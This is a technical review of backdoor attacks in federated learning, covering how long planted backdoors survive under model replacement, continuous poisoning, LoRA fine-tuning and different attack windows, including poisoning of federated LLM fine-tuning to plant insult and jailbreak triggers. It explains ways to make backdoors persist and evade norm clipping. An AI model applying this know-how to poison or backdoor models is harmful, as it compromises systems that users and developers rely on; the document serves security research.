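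Long unbroken runs of poisoning are rare. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten selected per round, the chance that ten consecutive rounds all contain a malicious client is about 2%. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) argues that such runs are also rare in real systems, so it poisons randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, using 100 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Reddit. The researchers chose those numbers so that the baseline attack would have some success. In a network of 80,000 clients with 100 selected per round, an attacker would need to control more than 80 of them to poison even one round in ten.

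### What the repeated attacks achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared repeated model replacement with repeated data poisoning. They varied the share of malicious clients and averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds. Malicious clients selected in the same round shared one scaled update under model replacement, but each submitted its own unscaled update under data poisoning.

On CIFAR-10, model replacement by an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning by one who controlled 20%. Over 100 rounds, the model-replacement attacker would submit about ten scaled updates, and the data-poisoning attacker about 200 unscaled ones. On the Reddit word-prediction task, model replacement reached a mean ASR of 50% with 0.01% of the clients, while data poisoning needed 2.5% for a similar result.

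The paper is inconsistent about the size of the Reddit gap. Its introduction gives eight malicious clients for model replacement and 400 for data poisoning, but 2.5% of 80,000 is 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, which is a large advantage either way. The advantage looks much smaller when measured in updates, because the server would average in about 50 unscaled updates from 400 malicious clients, or 250 from 2,000, and one scaled update counts for about 100 of them. Much of the advantage in clients comes from doing many rounds' worth of poisoning in one round.

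These means do not measure survival, because the attacker controls its clients throughout the 100 rounds and can renew the backdoor whenever the server selects one of them. On CIFAR-10, the server would select one about every ten rounds, so the mean depends mainly on how far the ASR falls between renewals.

The Reddit mean is harder to interpret because it also depends on when the server selected the attacker. The server would usually select the attacker once or not at all, so a high mean implies that the backdoor lasted for some time without renewal. But a backdoor that stayed at 100% from the first malicious update onwards would average 91% over many CIFAR-10 runs with one malicious client, and only 37% over many Reddit runs with eight. The reported Reddit mean of 50% is higher than that, so the server probably selected the attacker earlier or more often in this experiment than expected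 by chance, and the mean cannot be used to estimate the backdoor's lifespan.

### Costs compared with a single shot

Unscaled poisoning takes much longer to plant a backdoor. The baseline attack of Zhang and colleagues needed 40 poisoned updates. Under random selection, one malicious client among 100 would take about 400 rounds to submit that many, and eight among 80,000 would take about 4,000. Even then, 40 updates would probably not be enough, because the backdoor would fade between them.

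According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues raises the learning rate on backdoored inputs, which makes the model forget the backdoor so quickly that the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain it.

A long attack also gives the server more chances to detect it. Liu and colleagues warn that frequent participation by malicious clients might alert the server. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding individual updates, but if the server can read them, it can compare a client's behaviour across rounds. The attacker can participate often and remain inconspicuous by spreading the work over many clients, but this requires compromising more devices.

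An attacker who poisons many rounds can keep each update close to the size of a benign one. Dao and colleagues tested single-shot and continuous attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same fixed trigger. Norm clipping reduced the single-shot attack's ASR from 99.4% to zero, but it reduced the average ASR of the longer, unscaled attack only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

An attacker can also combine repetition with scaling, which requires both large updates and frequent participation. In two text experiments by Dao and colleagues, the attacker controlled 10% of all clients and used model replacement for 200 rounds. The ASR stayed above 95% throughout the attack, both for next-word prediction on Reddit and for classifying the sentiment of tweets. The sentiment model lost more than three percentage points of accuracy in the first attack round and then gradually recovered. However, the attacker needs many clients,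 since 10% means about 8,300 Reddit users in one experiment and 66,000 Twitter users in the other.

### Continuous poisoning of language models

The selection problem largely disappears when organisations rather than phones train a model together. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) expect federations that fine-tune large language models to consist of a few dozen to a few hundred companies, laboratories or similar institutions. All ten clients in their experiments take part in every round, so a single malicious organisation can poison continuously.

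The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion weights each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, about 17 million for LLaMA. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious. They poisoned half of their data from the first round onwards and multiplied their updates by 1.2. The paper gives the length of training as 20 rounds in one place and ten in another.

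The attack became much stronger as more clients joined it. Under plain averaging, the mean ASR across five kinds of trigger was about 10% with one malicious client, 16% with two and 38% with three. With four, it was 68% in the main experiment on LLaMA, where the backdoor made the model answer triggered prompts with insults. Results for individual triggers could be very irregular. For one trigger, the ASR was 0%, 36%, 4% and 81% as the number of malicious clients rose from one to four. Chen and colleagues call the attacks unstable and attribute this partly to the limited training capacity of federated fine-tuning.

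The weak result for a single malicious client would be expected if the backdoor accumulates slowly. That client supplied 10% of the updates in each round, about the same average share as in the image experiments of Dao and colleagues, but for at most 20 rounds instead of 300. Poisoning more of the local data partly compensates for a short attack. Raising the poisoned share of the data from 20% to 80% increased the average ASR from about 28% to 75%, according to the paper's table, although its text gives the lower figure as 38%.

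Some of the high success rates are weak evidence of a backdoor. In the jailbreak experiments, which aimed to make the model answer harmful requests, LLaMA complied with 40% to 47% of them without the trigger and 43% to 57% with it. The poisoning had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general. The insult backdoor was far more specific to its trigger, with an ASR of at most about 3% on prompts without it.

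Poisoning over many rounds may also damage the main task. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of about 256,000 under plain averaging, compared with 353 under their own defence. A model with a perplexity that high can barely predict ordinary language, so these attacks may not meet the usual requirement that the main task keeps working.

With ten clients and plain averaging, full model replacement would require scaling malicious updates by a factor of 10, but Chen and colleagues found that a factor of 2 already made the global model collapse into repeating "2024". Their malicious clients scaled their updates in every round, starting with the first. A single scaled update submitted near convergence might do less damage, but they did not test one. They also ran no clean rounds after the poisoning, so their results show how well the backdoor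 takes hold during an attack but not how long it survives afterward.

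## Why a backdoor fades after the attacker leaves

Benign clients gradually damage a backdoor without knowing it exists, because training the model on their own data changes the weights that store it. Researchers broadly agree on this, but *Chameleon* describes the reason backdoors vanish so fast as not fully understood.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare the backdoor's fading to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier task when it trains on a new one without the old data. The global model is trained on its main task in every round but on the backdoor only in rounds with an attacker. The researchers tried elastic weight consolidation, a known remedy that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task, but found no improvement. A likely reason is that the penalty has to apply during the later training, and the benign clients train without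 it.

### One weight at a time

Zhang and colleagues explain the fading with a model that differs from the global model in a single weight. The attacker raises this weight to a positive value that produces the backdoor, then leaves. Benign clients may push the weight back down in any later round. If the best model for the main task uses that weight, each round has some chance of erasing the backdoor, so the probability that it survives keeps falling.

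The argument is qualitative, but if each round had the same probability $p$ of erasing the backdoor, the backdoor would survive $s$ rounds with probability $(1-p)^s$. At $p = 2\%$, it would have about a 50% chance of lasting 34 rounds and a 13% chance of lasting 100.

A weight that benign clients never change would keep the attacker's value indefinitely, but benign training changes some weights much more than others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small number of "heavy hitter" weights account for most of the length of the combined benign gradient, the vector that determines the direction and size of each weight's change. A backdoor that depends on those weights is exposed to most of the change from benign training. Ordinary attacks don't avoid them, and a trigger made of common words increases the overlap between the weights the backdoor uses and those that benign clients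 change most.

The damage also depends on how sensitive the backdoor is to small changes in the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured this sensitivity using the backdoor loss, which is the model's error on the attacker's task. They computed the trace of its Hessian, the sum of the diagonal entries in the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is larger when the loss curves more sharply. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor from an ordinary attack had a trace of about 2,331 and lasted 116 rounds. The backdoor from a modified attack that avoids the heavy hitters had a trace of 668 and lasted 405 rounds. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the backdoor with the smaller trace also lasted longer.

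This supports the idea that flat backdoors are durable, but the comparison covers only two backdoors per task. The trace also predicts durability poorly across tasks. The traces on Sentiment140 were below 0.1, tens of thousands of times smaller than those on CIFAR-10, yet the backdoors lasted only 278 and 416 rounds.

### How an attack's effect passes from round to round

A real attack changes many weights at once. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, worked out what happens to such a change during benign training. (This is a different team from the one that studied fixed-frequency attacks.) They compare two versions of the same training run, one in which the malicious clients poison and one in which they train honestly. If $\bar{G}^t$ is the global model of the honest run, the attack's effect on the parameters is

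$$\delta^t = \bar{G}^t - G^t$$

Suppose that the server selects no malicious clients for a while. Both runs then involve the same clients and the same batches of data, and differ only in where each round starts. A step of local training moves a client's model against the gradient of its loss, by an amount that depends on the local learning rate $\alpha$. Two models that are $\delta$ apart have slightly different gradients, and to a first approximation the difference is $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the client's loss. After one step, the models are therefore $(I - \alpha H)\delta$ apart. Repeating this for $J$ local steps and averaging over the $m$ selected clients gives

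$$\delta^{t+1} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{J-1}\left(I - \alpha H_{k,j}^t\right)\right]\delta^t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{k,j}^t$ is the Hessian for client $k$ at local step $j$. The paper's formula uses $I$ for both the identity matrix and the number of local steps. It also lets the learning rate vary and weights clients by their share of the data, whereas the version above uses a constant rate and equal weights.

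This Hessian describes the benign loss's curvature, which determines how fast training undoes the attacker's change to the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor loss instead, and its curvature determines how much the backdoor weakens as the weights move.

In a direction where the benign loss has curvature $h$, one client's training multiplies the attack's effect by $(1-\alpha h)^J$. The table shows the result for a local learning rate of $\alpha = 0.01$ and $J = 20$ local steps, close to the values in Sun, Li and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST. The calculation assumes all clients have the same curvature.

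| Curvature $h$ of the benign loss | Effect left after 1 round | Effect left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| 1 | 82% | less than 0.01% |

Sun, Li and colleagues emphasise the case in the first row. Directions in which $H\delta = 0$ make up the kernel of the Hessian. Moving the model along them does not change the benign gradient, so benign training does not tend to move it back. If the attack's effect lies in the kernel for every selected client, it passes to the next round intact.

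Averaging also slows the removal of a backdoor, just as it makes one hard to plant, because it dilutes each client's update. If one client in ten sends an update that counteracts the backdoor and the other nine don't change the model in that direction, the global model receives only a tenth of the correction.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it should work better for the small steps of unscaled poisoning than for model replacement, which moves the global model much further at once. It also measures the gap between the two runs, not the backdoor itself. Sun, Li and colleagues assume that this gap is the main factor in the attack's success, but the honest model also changes, which could disrupt the backdoor even if the gap stayed the same.

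### Testing where the effect persists

Sun, Li and colleagues tested their explanation on Fashion-MNIST with 100 devices, five of them malicious. In each attack round, all five took part alongside five benign devices. To calculate $\delta$, the researchers had the malicious devices train twice, once honestly and once maliciously. They then measured the average of $H\delta$ during the next round of benign training.

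For the first attack, in round 5, the value was 3.56 and the effect quickly disappeared. For the nine later attacks, in rounds 11 to 93, it was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the model kept misclassifying the attacker's data until the next attack. This fits the theory, but $H\delta$ is also small whenever $\delta$ is small. From the third attack onwards, the previous attack was still working, so the malicious devices may have had little left to change. This concern applies less to the second attack, in round 11, because the first had already faded.

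In a second, more persuasive test, the researchers added a penalty to the malicious training that pushed $\delta$ towards the kernel. The penalty reduced the value in round 5 from 3.56 to 1.06 and those in rounds 60 and 67 to zero, and all three attacks became more effective.

These attacks used no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify chosen images. The derivation should also apply to backdoors, but the researchers did not test any. A backdoor may be harder to fit into the kernel because it has to work on every input with the trigger. When the attacker targeted a single image, two averaging rules that discount extreme values failed to remove the effect within ten rounds. With ten images, the effect was gone after five to nine rounds in all but one of 16 tests. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that several images need a larger region of parameter space. The comparison is rough because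 they judged the two cases by different criteria.

### A toy model of survival

A much simpler model shows how these effects could translate into a lifespan. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than fitted to an experiment. Let a single number $b(t)$ stand for the strength of the backdoor at round $t$. Benign training removes a fraction $\lambda$ of it in each round, and each round of poisoning adds an amount $s$:

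$$b(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,b(t) + s$$

Once the attacker leaves, $s = 0$ and the strength shrinks by the same fraction every round. Starting from zero, $K$ rounds of poisoning produce a strength of

$$b = \frac{s}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^K\right)$$

If the backdoor works as long as its strength is above 1, a backdoor that has strength $b_T$ when the attacker leaves survives for about

$$L \approx \frac{\ln b_T}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

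rounds. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and $s = 0.04$, the results are as follows.

| Attack | Strength at departure | Rounds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds of poisoning | 1.11 | 5 |
| 100 rounds of poisoning | 1.73 | 27 |
| 200 rounds of poisoning | 1.96 | 33 |
| Single shot that sets $b = 1.5$ | 1.50 | 20 |

Extending the attack from 40 to 100 rounds increases survival more than fivefold, because the backdoor takes 35 rounds to become strong enough to work. Doubling the attack to 200 rounds adds only six more rounds of survival. The backdoor's strength levels off at $s/\lambda = 2$, so no backdoor planted this way survives for more than 34 rounds, however long the attack lasts. The single-shot backdoor survives about as long as one planted gradually over 69 rounds.

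The overwriting rate matters at least as much as the backdoor's strength. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.01 would extend the single-shot backdoor's survival from 20 rounds to 40, and doubling it to 0.04 would cut survival to nine. In this model, attack timing affects survival only through how strong the backdoor is when the attacker leaves and how fast benign training is overwriting it at that stage.

Real backdoors fade less regularly. In *STAIN-FL*, success rates fell rapidly while they were above 40% but then stayed at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In one configuration of the sparse attack, the rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. A single constant $\lambda$ does not naturally produce this pattern, but a mixture of rates can. Suppose a backdoor has a total strength of 1.5, of which 1.0 fades by 10% per round and 0.5 by 0.1% per round. After 20 rounds the total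 is down to 0.61, but after 200 it is still 0.41. The analysis by Sun, Li and colleagues suggests such a mixture, since the benign loss curves more in some directions than in others. A similar pattern could also arise if the success rate is not proportional to the backdoor's strength.

In the toy model, the backdoor's strength can only fall once the attack is over, so the model cannot reproduce the fading and recovery that Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. It also treats $s$ as constant, although poisoned updates tend to add less as the backdoor grows stronger, and it leaves out random variation in which clients take part.

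The most important omission may be that the attack pattern could change the overwriting rate $\lambda$. That could explain why a sparse attack in *STAIN-FL* left a longer-lasting backdoor than a continuous one, although sparse attacks reached lower peaks. If $\lambda$ were the same for both, the stronger backdoor would last longer. Different schedules may store the backdoor in different weights, some of which benign training changes more than others.

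### Benign data that conflicts with the backdoor

*Chameleon* provides the most direct evidence on what speeds up overwriting. The attacker used seven pictures of cars in front of vertically striped walls to train a model that labels such cars as birds, then replaced the global model with it. The researchers removed one type of image at a time from the data of the benign clients that trained the model afterwards.

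The backdoor lasted much longer when the benign data had no images of ordinary cars, and faded sooner when it had no images of birds. Removing other classes made little difference. Since the attack was the same each time, the differences must come from the benign data, though the experiment covers only one backdoor on one dataset.

*Chameleon* calls the ordinary cars "interferers". They look much like the poisoned images but carry the correct label, so training on them pulls the model's output for those images back towards "car". It calls the birds "facilitators", because training on them keeps reinforcing the label the attacker wants. This also helps explain why a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker trains on clean images as well as poisoned ones. A model that has seen both kinds of car can learn to tell them apart, so later training on ordinary cars conflicts less with the backdoor.

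Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. In one, the attacker mislabelled images from one class as another. The backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 attack was shorter (200 poisoned rounds instead of 250). Both datasets have 50,000 training images, split here among 1,000 clients, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. A client would therefore hold about five images of the attacked class on CIFAR-10, while only about half the clients would hold any on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer lifespan to this scarcity. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, so scarcity may not account for the whole gap.

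Text triggers show a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues shortened a trigger phrase from three common words to two and then one, the lifespan of the ordinary attack fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32. They argue that benign updates will almost always overwrite the embedding of a single common word.

Dao and colleagues compared a fixed pixel pattern with an edge-case backdoor, which uses inputs from outside the normal data as its trigger. On FEMNIST, the fixed pattern lasted 48 rounds and the edge-case backdoor lasted 198. They suggest that a fixed pattern relies on a memorised link between the pattern and the target label, which weakens as the model trains on ordinary, correctly labelled images. But the edge-case backdoor also started with a higher success rate (91.6% compared with 65.2%), so it may have lasted longer without fading more slowly.

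A backdoor's success rate when the attacker leaves is not enough to predict how long it will survive. The same fixed-pattern attack had a lower success rate on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST when the attacker left, but its backdoor lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and only 48 on FEMNIST. The networks, datasets and number of clients per round all differed, so it is unclear which of them made the CIFAR-10 backdoor fade more slowly.

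Whether every backdoor eventually disappears is an open question. *Chameleon* argues that catastrophic forgetting will inevitably erase any backdoor, no matter how strong the attacker is. But under the formula of Sun, Li and colleagues, an effect can persist indefinitely if it lies where the benign loss is flat. In *SPA*, an attack that makes triggered inputs resemble the target class inside the model kept its success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack window. This suggests that a backdoor may fade very little if it does not conflict with benign training, but a finite experiment cannot show that it would last forever.

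### Stage of training and rarely updated weights

The stage of training affects both how far benign training moves the model and how strongly the benign loss pulls the attacker's change back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors injected in the first rounds soon disappeared, which they explain by the first effect, because early benign updates are large and consistent. Sun, Li and colleagues' explanation relies on the second. The two effects could operate together, and the rapid loss of the round-5 attack on Fashion-MNIST is consistent with either. In the toy model, both would appear as a high $\lambda$ that falls as the global model converges.

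Some weights receive few updates at any stage, most clearly the embeddings of rare words. In image models, where the problem is less obvious, Sun, Li and colleagues found that more than 60% of the entries in the benign Hessian were zero in most training steps, which leaves many directions in which an attack's effect could persist.

Uneven data may create more of these directions. A client with only a few classes of image trains only part of the network, so its Hessian is likely to have a larger kernel. In every comparison in the ten-image tests, the attack's effect lasted at least one round longer when clients had unevenly distributed data. Real federated systems usually have uneven data, so experiments that distribute it evenly may underestimate how long an attack's effect lasts.

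The evidence on model size is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors were much harder to erase from GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, than from a smaller word-prediction network, and suggest that large-capacity models retain backdoors better. But *Chameleon* reports that backdoors from earlier attacks faded quickly in deeper image networks. GPT-2 also differs from the smaller network in design, so its capacity may not be why its backdoors were harder to erase.

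### The server learning rate

The formula of Sun, Li and colleagues assumes that the global model becomes the average of the local models, which corresponds to a server learning rate of $\eta = 1$. For other rates, the part of the model that the server leaves in place carries the attack's effect forward unchanged. If local training preserves a share $\rho$ of the effect on average, the overwriting rate is

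$$\lambda = \eta\,(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, for example, the attack loses 20% of its effect per round at $\eta = 1$, but only 2% at $\eta = 0.1$.

This fits what Dao and colleagues found, that a higher rate makes the model both learn and forget the backdoor faster. They tested a fixed-pattern attack under plain averaging, and they attribute both effects to recent updates having more influence. Some of those updates are poisoned during the attack, and all of them are benign afterwards.

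Judging by the toy model, this result may depend on how long the attack lasts. Doubling the server learning rate roughly doubles both $\lambda$ and $s$, so the backdoor's maximum strength stays at 2, but the backdoor approaches it sooner.

| Rounds of poisoning | Survival with $\lambda = 0.02$, $s = 0.04$ | Survival with $\lambda = 0.04$, $s = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 100 | 27 rounds | 16 rounds |
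| 300 | 34 rounds | 16 rounds |

The higher rate shortens a backdoor's survival after a long attack, as Dao and colleagues found with their standard window of 300 rounds. After a short attack, the higher rate lengthens survival, because a backdoor trained at the lower rate has barely reached the working threshold when the attacker leaves. Dao and colleagues did not report testing this effect.

In model replacement, an attacker who knows $\eta$ sets the scaling factor to $m/\eta$. A higher rate therefore does not make the planted backdoor stronger, but it still speeds up the backdoor's removal. It also reduces the scaling factor, which makes the attacker's update less conspicuous.

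Based on tests with a single type of trigger, Dao and colleagues recommend a server learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between resisting an attack and recovering from one.

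## How the length of an attack affects survival

Backdoors tend to last longer when the attack runs for more rounds, even if the extra rounds barely raise the attack success rate. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the number of poisoned rounds. Comparisons between single-shot and continuous attacks are harder to interpret because they differ in much more than length.

### Attack windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds

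Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, varied the attack window on a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. The network had 85.9 million weights and had already been trained on photographs. Clients then adapted it over 1,500 rounds to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images showing ten kinds of land use.

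The server drew ten of 100 clients per round and clipped the length of every update. Five malicious clients added a small red square to a quarter of their training images and relabelled those images as the target class. The researchers removed these clients when the attack window closed.

With five malicious clients, about 58% of rounds would contain no poisoned update. The second column of the table gives the expected number in each window.

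| Attack window | Expected poisoned updates | ASR at the end | Triggered inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds | 20 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| 70 rounds | 35 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 rounds | 50 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The final success rates for the shortest and longest attack windows differed by only 6.3 percentage points. But the backdoor lasted more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round one, when measured with an ASR threshold of 60%.

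The ASR doesn't show this difference because it measures only how many triggered inputs produce the attacker's output. A classifier gives every class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. A triggered image counts as a success whether the target class leads by a tiny margin or a wide one, but benign training can reverse a tiny lead much more easily. Once almost every triggered image is classified as the target class, more poisoning can still widen the margins without changing the ASR.

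The failure rates show roughly how much the ASR understates the differences between the windows. The longest window left about one thirtieth as many failures as the shortest. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(\mathrm{ASR}/(1-\mathrm{ASR}))$, the three windows end at 2.7, 4.7 and 6.2, from shortest to longest, and the 60% threshold is at 0.4. If benign training lowered the log-odds by the same amount each round, the backdoor from the longest window would last about 2.6 times as long as the one from the shortest, which would account for most of the observed difference. The constant rate is an assumption, and the value of 6.2 is imprecise because it is based on only about five failures (0.2% of the 2,700 test images).

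It is unclear when Vuillod and colleagues start counting a lifespan. They report a lifespan of more than 1,500 rounds in a 1,500-round run, which suggests that they count from the start of training. But they also report a lifespan of 90 rounds after a 200-round attack window, which makes sense only if they count from the end of the attack. The main finding holds either way. If the figures included the attack window, survival after the attack would have grown by even more than a factor of three.

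A more serious problem is that all three attack windows opened in the first round of fine-tuning, so the longer ones also closed later. The model reached 95% accuracy on its main task in only seven rounds, but its weights may still have been changing faster at round 40 than at round 100. Backdoors from longer attacks could therefore have survived longer partly because the weights were changing more slowly when those attacks ended. Comparing windows of different lengths that all closed in the same round would separate the effect of an attack's length from the effect of when it ends.

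### More poisoned rounds late in training

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They attacked a word-prediction model late in its training on Reddit posts, starting from the same main-task accuracy each time. One of the ten clients in each round was malicious, and the attack lasted 40, 60, 80 or 100 consecutive rounds. The model had already trained for almost 2,000 rounds, so the longest attack ended at nearly the same stage of training as the shortest.

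The table shows how many rounds the backdoor from the baseline attack lasted at a 50% threshold, for three types of trigger phrase.

| Poisoned rounds | "People in [place] are" | "[Skin colour] people are" | "Roads in [place] are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

The baseline attack already reached a 100% ASR on every trigger within 40 rounds, but poisoning 2.5 times as many rounds made the lifespan five to nine times as long. For all three triggers, the lifespan grew less from 80 to 100 rounds than from 60 to 80. This would fit the toy model, in which the lifespan levels off, but four points per trigger are too few to establish that it does so here.

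Longer attacks also deliver more poison, so the experiment does not show whether time or quantity matters. Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that quantity alone does not determine how long a backdoor lasts. They raised the number of clients per round to 100, again with one malicious client, and poisoned 150 rounds. Each poisoned update had a tenth of its usual weight, so all 150 together carried as much weight as 15 in the ten-client experiment. With the skin-colour trigger, the baseline backdoor lasted 56 rounds, compared with 17 after 40 poisoned rounds in the ten-client experiment. One possible reason is that an average over 100 clients varies less from round to round, which may slow the overwriting.

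### Why LoRA rank has opposite effects

Vuillod and colleagues also tested low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes it cheaper for clients to fine-tune a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in a weight matrix. With LoRA, the original matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and clients train two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ is a $p \times q$ matrix, then $A$ is $p \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times q$, where $r$ is the rank. A low rank reduces the number of trainable weights and limits the kinds of changes clients can make.

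Each matrix adapted this way has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries. At rank 2, $A$ and $B$ together have 3,072 entries. Across the whole network, clients trained about 81,400 weights instead of 85.9 million. The researchers used a variant of LoRA that initializes $A$ and $B$ from the dominant part of the original matrix and freezes the remainder, but standard LoRA led to the same conclusions.

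With a 30-round attack window, a low rank seemed to protect the model. The baseline attack's final attack success rate (ASR) was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2, and backdoors faded sooner at lower ranks. With A3FL, an attack that keeps re-optimising its trigger, the backdoor lasted 400 rounds at rank 32 and 90 at rank 8.

A 200-round window reversed the order. The table shows results for the baseline attack, with lifespans at a 60% threshold.

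| Trained weights | Rounds to 95% ASR on EuroSAT | Lifespan on EuroSAT | Lifespan on CIFAR-10 | Lifespan on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 330 | 90 | 365 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 30 | 767 | 200 | 699 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 32 | 960 | 203 | 887 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 53 | more than 1,500 | 230 | 986 |

A low rank slows learning in general, which hinders the attacker at first but helps the backdoor survive later. When the attack continued without a time limit, the ASR stayed low until about round 15, while the model was learning its main task, and then began to rise. The rank-2 model needed 53 rounds to reach a 95% ASR, so a 30-round attack ended before the backdoor had fully formed. After 200 rounds, every version had a fully formed backdoor, and they differed only in how quickly benign training erased it.

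The second effect is clearest in the rank-32 model. It reached a 95% ASR only one round later than the fully trained model, but its backdoor lasted more than twice as long. The difference in survival is therefore unlikely to come from how fast the attackers planted the backdoor.

Vuillod and colleagues also measured how much the weights changed every 50 rounds. After round 500, the changes were about 50 times smaller in the rank-2 model than in the fully trained one. A thousand rounds after the attack, the rank-2 model still represented triggered images as similar to the target class, whereas the fully trained model again grouped them with their true classes. In the toy model's terms, a lower rank reduces both the strength that each poisoned round adds and the fraction that benign training removes.

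Rank has less effect on CIFAR-10, where backdoor lifespans at the three LoRA ranks differ by at most 30 rounds. The gap between LoRA and full training is much more consistent. On all three datasets, backdoors last at least 1.9 times as long under LoRA as under full training.

### The amount of poison in a fixed window

The same researchers kept the window at 200 rounds and changed the number of malicious clients, which varies the amount of poison but not the attack's length. The expected number of poisoned updates is 40 with two malicious clients, 100 with five and 200 with ten.

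| Malicious clients | Rounds to 95% ASR, all weights | Lifespan, all weights | Rounds to 95% ASR, rank 2 | Lifespan, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 369 | 186 | 589 |
| 5 | 29 | 330 | 53 | more than 1,500 |
| 10 | 18 | 363 | 31 | 1,254 |

In the fully trained model, five times as much poison barely changed how long the backdoor survived. The backdoor may already have been as strong as it could get, since even two malicious clients reached a 95% ASR halfway through the window. But the attackers also left in the same round in all three cases, so the lifespan may have depended mainly on how far training had progressed by then.

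The stage of training cannot explain the rank-2 results. Two malicious clients reached a 95% attack success rate only 14 rounds before the attack window closed, and their backdoor lasted less than half as long as the others. More poison therefore seems to help while the backdoor is forming, but much less once it is established.

Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. At rank 2, the backdoor lasted more than 1,500 rounds when 25% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned, 1,166 rounds at 50%, and more than 1,500 rounds at 100%. There is no obvious reason for the shorter lifespan at 50%.

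### How attack length changes the ranking of attacks

Short attacks favor methods that plant the backdoor quickly. Vuillod and colleagues found that A3FL's backdoor lasted longest when the fully trained model was poisoned for 30 rounds, but the ranking of attacks was very different after 200 rounds. They conclude that A3FL's apparent durability comes from how fast it plants the backdoor, not from greater resistance to overwriting.

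The distributed attack, in which each malicious client trains on one part of the trigger, benefits from more time. It was particularly effective with a 200-round window in the fully trained model. At rank 2, however, it had a shorter lifespan than the baseline, as did Neurotoxin, which Zhang and colleagues designed to avoid frequently updated weights. The researchers write that these two attacks also planted their backdoors more slowly at rank 2, but their table shows both reaching a 95% ASR one or two rounds before the baseline.

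The number of attackers can distort the ranking too. Vuillod and colleagues point out that the original test of the distributed attack gave it four times as many malicious clients as the baseline, because each client poisoned its data with only a quarter of the trigger's pixels. Later comparisons often give both attacks the same number of malicious clients, so the distributed attack takes longer to implant its backdoor.

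Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on attack length. After 40 poisoned rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted three to six times as long as the baseline's. After 100 rounds, they still lasted 4.3 times as long for the trigger about people in a place, but only 1.6 times as long for the skin-colour trigger and 1.1 times as long for the road trigger. A claim that one attack is several times more durable than another may therefore hold only for the attack length tested.

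### Spacing between poisoned rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoning every other round. With the skin-colour trigger, the baseline's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51. They attribute this to benign clients partly erasing the backdoor between poisoned rounds.

The size of the effect depends on what an attack number of 80 means in this test. If the attack spanned 80 rounds, it contained 40 poisoned updates, and the comparison with 40 consecutive rounds is fair. If it contained 80 poisoned updates, it should be compared with 80 consecutive rounds, which gave lifespans of 78 and 123. Spacing would then have cut the baseline lifespan by 86% instead of 35%. Either way, the spaced attack left a less durable backdoor.

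*STAIN-FL* found the opposite in one comparison, where a sparse attack's backdoor faded more slowly than a continuous attack's. The tasks and attacks differ, so there is no general rule that poisoning consecutive rounds makes a backdoor last longer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attackers that planted different backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. The attackers submitted one scaled update each, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor's ASR reached nearly 100% when its attacker submitted the update, then fell almost to zero by the next attack. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average ASR was below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a single attacker on CIFAR-10 in the same study, the ASR recovered to nearly 70%. The later scaled updates probably caused much of the decline, although the two tests also followed the backdoors for different lengths of time.

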